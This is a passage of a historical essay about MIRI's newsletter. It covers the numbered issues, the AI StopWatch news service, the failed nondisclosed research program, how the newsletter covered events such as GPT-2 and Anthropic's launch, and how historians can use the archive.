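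Most of the discussion was about the departure of the Agent Foundations team. A commenter asked why MIRI would not even host such research, since the point of halting AI development was to gain time for it. The commenter also wondered whether an institute that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence needed another new name. A MIRI staff member, evidently Bensinger, replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in this line of research to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

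Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision and then dropped it. After talking to the team, this person concluded that the researchers would be better off with their own budget and agenda, and was helping them find a legal home.

Two others argued over whom MIRI should address. One wanted it to answer well-informed skeptics, who might find a flaw in its case for doom, and complained that MIRI's leaders hardly used the forum it had created. The other thought policymakers without fixed views mattered more, and expected them to ask different questions than LessWrong's regular users would. MIRI's new strategy was closer to the second view, and a newsletter cross-posted to LessWrong was unlikely to reach many policymakers.

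Bensinger later posted newsletter material on LessWrong. A 2025 post on his profile about Yudkowsky and Soares's then-forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a newsletter's headings. A March 2026 post has the same opening as that month's newsletter.

### Numbered issues and AI StopWatch

By 2026 the issues were numbered. MIRI published "MIRI Newsletter #125" on March 19, 2026, according to a copy of its blog saved the next day by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger wrote the issue, which opened with *The AI Doc*, a documentary about to reach cinemas.

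MIRI apparently numbers its newsletters from Muehlhauser's first, which fits the number of issues in the archive. In the stored copy that has the second half of 2020 on page 5, the four pages before it list 24 issues from later years. Adding the 66 issues that came before those makes 90. The June 2026 issue is #126, which leaves 36, one for each month from July 2012 to June 2015. The sum works only if #126 was the newest issue when that copy was stored, but such an exact fit would otherwise be quite a coincidence.

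Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger also signed #126, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), on June 30. They reviewed a whole quarter under headings such as "MIRI media highlights" and "Other updates & links", and the second again mixed MIRI's news with other people's. They still included some research, such as six papers by the Technical Governance Team that were to appear at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also summarized two of the team's older papers. In one, the team compared four ways governments might deal with advanced AI and found that only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In the other, it drafted a treaty to bring about such a halt.

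The editors asked readers to review the film, share two graphics, join a march in San Francisco and urge their political representatives to support an international halt. Donors had come first in July 2012, but in #126 the editors mentioned donations only to report that some generous ones had arrived.

Their main announcement was AI StopWatch, a daily news service by MIRI's writers and analysts. Mitch Howe, a former teacher on the communications team, described it in *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, which a colleague posted on a forum for effective altruists. Howe wrote that the team launched the service in May 2026 after a month of closed testing. It publishes two to five posts a day, seven days a week, with a digest every evening and a podcast of ten to twenty minutes.

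Howe thought the news about AI was confusing because reporters start from incompatible assumptions. In one article AI is about to take every job, while in another from the same day it is a useless fraud. Over six months he and his colleagues had collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items. He had Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, pick out up to four unstated assumptions in each item, then group and rank them once a week. After someone threw a firebomb at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's gate on April 10, Howe saw a modest rise in items that treated AI as a threat to human survival. Items that called such fears dangerous or a marketing trick soon outnumbered them. Howe called his method crude and reported no human check of Claude's labels, so his charts are better treated as an explanation of why the team started the service than as a measurement of the press.

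He wanted a site that he could recommend to his mother, to journalists and to his representative in Congress. The service covers jobs, robots and privacy in the hope that people who come for those subjects will also read about the danger of extinction. Its tagline is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction".

AI StopWatch has taken over part of what "News and links" used to do. At the end of #126, the editors wrote that much else had happened that quarter, including new AI models and a papal encyclical, and referred readers to StopWatch. Bensinger covered outside news for all of February 2018 in four bullet points, and StopWatch can publish more posts than that in a day. But Bensinger chose his items for people who already supported MIRI and followed its field, and Howe doesn't expect such people to need StopWatch.

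MIRI may have published a newer issue. In early November 2026 the latest post on its blog began with the heading "Meeting the moment" and the sentence "The global conversation on AI has begun." The post appeared above an article for the first anniversary of the book, which Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) had also posted on LessWrong on September 16 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (So8res is Soares's user name), so it probably dates from the second half of September or from October. Like #126 it begins with a section heading, and it would fit a quarterly schedule after March and June. But the blog's front page gives it no number or category, and nothing else confirms that it is #127.

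## What the issues record about the field and what they leave out

During Bensinger's time at the newsletter, MIRI announced and abandoned its largest research effort of the period, which it also described at length elsewhere. Comparing those descriptions with the newsletter's coverage shows how much a historian could learn from the issues alone.

### A research program from announcement to failure

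On November 26, 2018, MIRI told subscribers about its new research in one 45-word sentence. Soares had written a long post about the research, MIRI's focus on "deconfusion", "our decision to default to nondisclosure on new results", and why more people than readers might think should work at MIRI. Bensinger didn't explain "deconfusion" or define the nondisclosure policy. His next paragraph was about the fundraiser, which began that day.

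Two years later, MIRI opened the December 2020 issue by reporting that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" on this research. It was scaling the work back and looking for approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem.

Between these two issues, the newsletter carried mostly good news. In December 2018 MIRI welcomed Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell. In MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019), Bensinger announced five new research staff, with a sixth to come, and linked to a comment by Soares on how nondisclosure worked in practice. In MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020), he thanked about 240 donors for more than $526,000, including $67,484 from the first 20 seconds of Giving Tuesday.

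The issues also regularly listed new papers and posts, but these were a poor guide to the hidden research. In MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), for example, Bensinger listed four forum posts, at least three of them on decision theory. He also quoted Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, who wanted safety researchers to prioritize methods that work without a model of human beings. In its 2019 fundraiser post, MIRI gave snapshots of its staff's current work and warned that it was not presenting them as representative. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, said more plainly that the public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". A subscriber who remembered the policy could guess that the lists left something out, but not that the missing work was MIRI's main project.

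Soares described that project in *2018 Update* (2018). The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern machine learning, which improves a system through many small adjustments. Soares wanted a method that would apply as widely but produce systems people could understand and align from the start. His colleagues were also looking for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and running experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, which is probably part of why Bensinger led the next issue with Kmett.

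Soares used "deconfusion" to mean reaching the point where one can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which he had muddled ideas about at ten but could think about clearly at twenty because he had learned what mathematicians since Georg Cantor had worked out.

Under the new policy, most results would stay inside MIRI unless the staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. The main question was whether a better understanding of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which puts guaranteed bounds on the error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory was his example of the other kind of result. It can't recognize a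 cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and similar results might speed up the technology MIRI was afraid of. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea would be, so he favored delay.

Another of his reasons concerned how researchers think. Many at MIRI, himself included, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He also doubted outsiders were missing much, since few had found a use for MIRI's earlier theories.

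Soares expected the nondisclosure policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, reduce the feedback it received, and give donors less to judge it by. The policy may have reduced donations. According to Timelines, MIRI's winter fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI (2019) had set a goal of $1 million for the 2019 drive. In its own review, MIRI listed nondisclosure as one of eight possible reasons for the decline, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the policy. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, still granted it $7.7 million in February 2020.

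Recruitment seems to have held up. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gave a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019 and counted three so far. If the five hires in the December 2019 issue were in addition to those three, MIRI came close to its target.

MIRI later recalled reporting in December 2019 that it was disappointed with the concrete results of its research, although it felt it was making "steady progress". That month's newsletter opened with the fundraiser, the hires and a chance to have donations matched. Subscribers probably had to follow the link to the fundraiser post to learn of the disappointment.

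A year later the accounts differed more. In Bourgon's post, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff were leaving, and others would try to rescue parts of the work. MIRI's leaders had not become enthusiastic about anyone else's approach either.

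The newsletter's phrase "less concrete progress than we expected" is accurate, but it omits that Soares and Yudkowsky, two of the three people whose ideas were behind the program, had stopped making it their main work. A short LessWrong post, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), is blunter and opens with Soares's words "largely failed". Bensinger had less reason than usual to soften the news for donors, since MIRI was not running a fundraiser that winter, and he put it at the top of the issue. He may simply have condensed it too much.

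Neither the newsletter nor the long posts describe what the researchers built, so an outsider can't tell whether the theory was at fault. Donors kept giving despite the bad news. Five months later, in MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021), Bensinger announced the two largest individual gifts in MIRI's history, about $15.6 million from an anonymous supporter and $4.3 million from Buterin.

### Five outside events

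Bensinger's coverage of other organizations is easier to check, because the dates of the main events are well known. The table shows how he covered five of them: the founding of OpenAI, the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, the releases of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the launch of Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. The word counts exclude bare link labels.

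| Event | First issue to report it | Bensinger's own words | Quoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | January 2016 | 31 | 0 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | April 2016 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | March 2019 | 15 | 80 |
| GPT-3, late May 2020 | June 2020 | 37 | 43 |
| Anthropic's launch, late May 2021 | June 2021 | 18 | 13 |

All five events appear, each in the issue for the following month. Only the delay in covering GPT-2 stands out, because Bensinger sent the February 2019 issue eleven days after GPT-2's release and did not mention it. But this is an easy test, since newspapers also covered most of these events and a monthly digest of AI news that missed them would have been of little use.

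An item's length in the newsletter is not a guide to its importance. In MIRI's *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021), Bensinger used 31 words for Anthropic, 13 of them from the company's description of its goal. The next item, a call for applications from two grantmaking funds, runs to 102 words. A reader at the time had no reason to think that the Anthropic item mattered more.

Bensinger also left readers to work out what the news meant. In January 2016, he and McCaleb reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had formed "a new $1 billion nonprofit", and gave two links to explanations of its plans. Bensinger did not say whether he thought another well-funded AI laboratory was good or bad for safety, though MIRI's staff must have had opinions about it.

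Bensinger interpreted AlphaGo's results a little more, though before its famous match against Lee. He called its 5–0 win over the European champion "a major break from trend in Go progress", according to Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter* (2016). He reported the win over Lee more flatly. The item in Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's April AI News and Other Updates* (2016) consists of the score, links to commentary on the five games, and South Korea's decision to put more money into AI. Bensinger listed Yudkowsky's writing on what the game-playing programs showed separately, in six words, under MIRI's own news.

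GPT-2 evidently interested Bensinger because OpenAI was withholding the full version for fear of misuse, four months after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its own results. MIRI said only that the model showed "meaningful progress" on many language tasks, then quoted OpenAI at length on its reasons for the decision. The next link was to an article in The Verge that discussed OpenAI's concerns together with MIRI's disclosure policies.

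In June 2020, MIRI quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who called GPT-3 "terrifying" because it was small compared with what was possible and crudely trained, yet the gains from greater size showed no sign of running out. Later that summer, MIRI linked to an essay by its researcher Abram Demski on how "honest" GPT-3 was, and to a collection of users' experiences with the model.

The June 2021 issue also has a rarer item, Bensinger's survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%, and MIRI's staff were more pessimistic than most. People who already think the danger is high are more likely to take such jobs, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. They are still more useful than most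 of the links around them because they record what specialists in the risk believed at the time.

### Shah's summaries and Hoskin's reviews

From 2018, readers could learn what was in the papers from the *Alignment Newsletter*, in which the researcher Rohin Shah and his contributors summarized new work and added their opinions. In his entry on GPT-2, Shah explained that OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in a text. He warned that some of the sample texts had been cherry-picked, and thought they were especially good at keeping track of what had come much earlier. Someone studying what alignment researchers made of GPT-2 would learn more from that entry than from Bensinger's 95 words.

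Bensinger seems to have seen the difference himself. He sent readers to Shah for further discussion of GPT-3. In December 2020 he also linked to Shah's overview of Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for thinking about agents and one of MIRI's most important public results of the year. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, had written the best short guide to the framework in MIRI's newsletter.

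Shah's newsletter was nominally weekly, but it averaged about three issues every four weeks between the twelfth, in late June 2018, and issue 173, dated July 21, 2022. Issue 173 is the latest episode of the audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. It is dated nine days before Bensinger's last issue, so two of the field's regular records stopped in the same month.

Ben Hoskin reviewed the AI safety literature every year for donors and compared the organizations that produced it. MIRI listed the 2020 edition among its outside links. In his review for 2019, for example, he found FHI's research more varied than MIRI's and wrote that FHI's past work had impressed him a great deal. Bensinger couldn't easily have published such comparisons, since the newsletter belonged to one of the organizations under review. But Hoskin had trouble reviewing MIRI, because he worked mostly from published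 research and MIRI's program published almost none.

Neither of them kept a monthly record like Bensinger's. A historian can use his issues to find out when a researcher changed jobs, which posts were vacant, when a grant was open for applications, or how much donors had given by a certain date. He occasionally recorded arguments too. In December 2020 he quoted Beth Barnes of OpenAI on a flaw in "debate", a proposal to have AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge a claim too complicated to check directly. Supporters had hoped the debaters could establish whether a huge argument was sound by examining small parts of it. Barnes thought this might fail when an argument had flaws the debaters couldn't find.

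### Using the archive

The newsletter's obvious weakness as a record of the field is that one organization chose everything in it. Hoskin's reviews, which go back to December 2016, and Shah's newsletter, which began in 2018, partly correct for this, but both writers moved in the same circles as MIRI and started later than Bensinger.

Bensinger rarely states his own judgments in the newsletter. In May 2021 he linked to an essay by Eli Tyre on how to prepare for "final crunch time", the last period before AGI, and added caveats in brackets. He wrote that some people could have far more effect now than on the eve of AGI, and that some preparations would fail if no clear warning came. Researchers can look for his views in bracketed comments like these and in his choice of quotations.

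Old links are another difficulty, because some posts have moved. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, for example, gave way to a new site, the AI Alignment Forum, in 2018. Bensinger often gave a title without a summary, which was hard on readers at the time but helps now, because a title is usually enough to find a moved post. This doesn't work where he used only numbers. In the item on AlphaGo's match, he labeled the links to commentary on the five games only 1 to 5, and a plain-text copy doesn't include their addresses.

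Some stored copies of Bensinger's issues, like those of Muehlhauser's, are missing whole lists. One copy of MIRI's March 2016 issue has nothing under "Research updates", and FLI's copy of Bensinger's February 2018 issue has nothing under "Updates". Readers can fill these gaps by comparing copies. For most months in the second half of 2015, MIRI's blog listing also includes the start of the research list.

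The archive is most useful for its dates. If an issue hasn't been changed since it was published, its writer knew of everything in it by the date it carries. The issues also preserve figures that MIRI later revised, such as the provisional result of $526,000 in the January 2020 issue. The date is more reliable than the month in the title, since the "June 2021" issue is dated July 1.

Later writers have made little use of this material, judging by the most detailed history of MIRI, by Timelines. Of its 266 references, 15 are to newsletter issues. Six of those are to Muehlhauser's issues, five to Stewart's and only four to Bensinger's, even though Muehlhauser produced less than half as many issues as Bensinger and Stewart had sent only a handful when the history was last extended.

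The main reason is probably the format. Muehlhauser's early issues and Stewart's report news in full sentences that a historian can cite. Bensinger mostly linked to other pages, and a careful writer who follows a link will cite the linked page instead. The count therefore misses anyone who used his issues as an index. It also covers only one history, whose editors list MIRI's strategy updates and annual reviews, but not the newsletters, among the work still to do.

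Three of the four citations are for simple facts: the start of Garrabrant's series on Cartesian frames, the decision not to hold a fundraiser in 2020, and the bounty for the Visible Thoughts Project. The fourth, to the July 2022 issue, is for the claim that MIRI paused its newsletter and its public communications to refine its internal strategy. The part about public communications can't be right, since Bensinger kept posting on LessWrong and Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* while the newsletter was paused.
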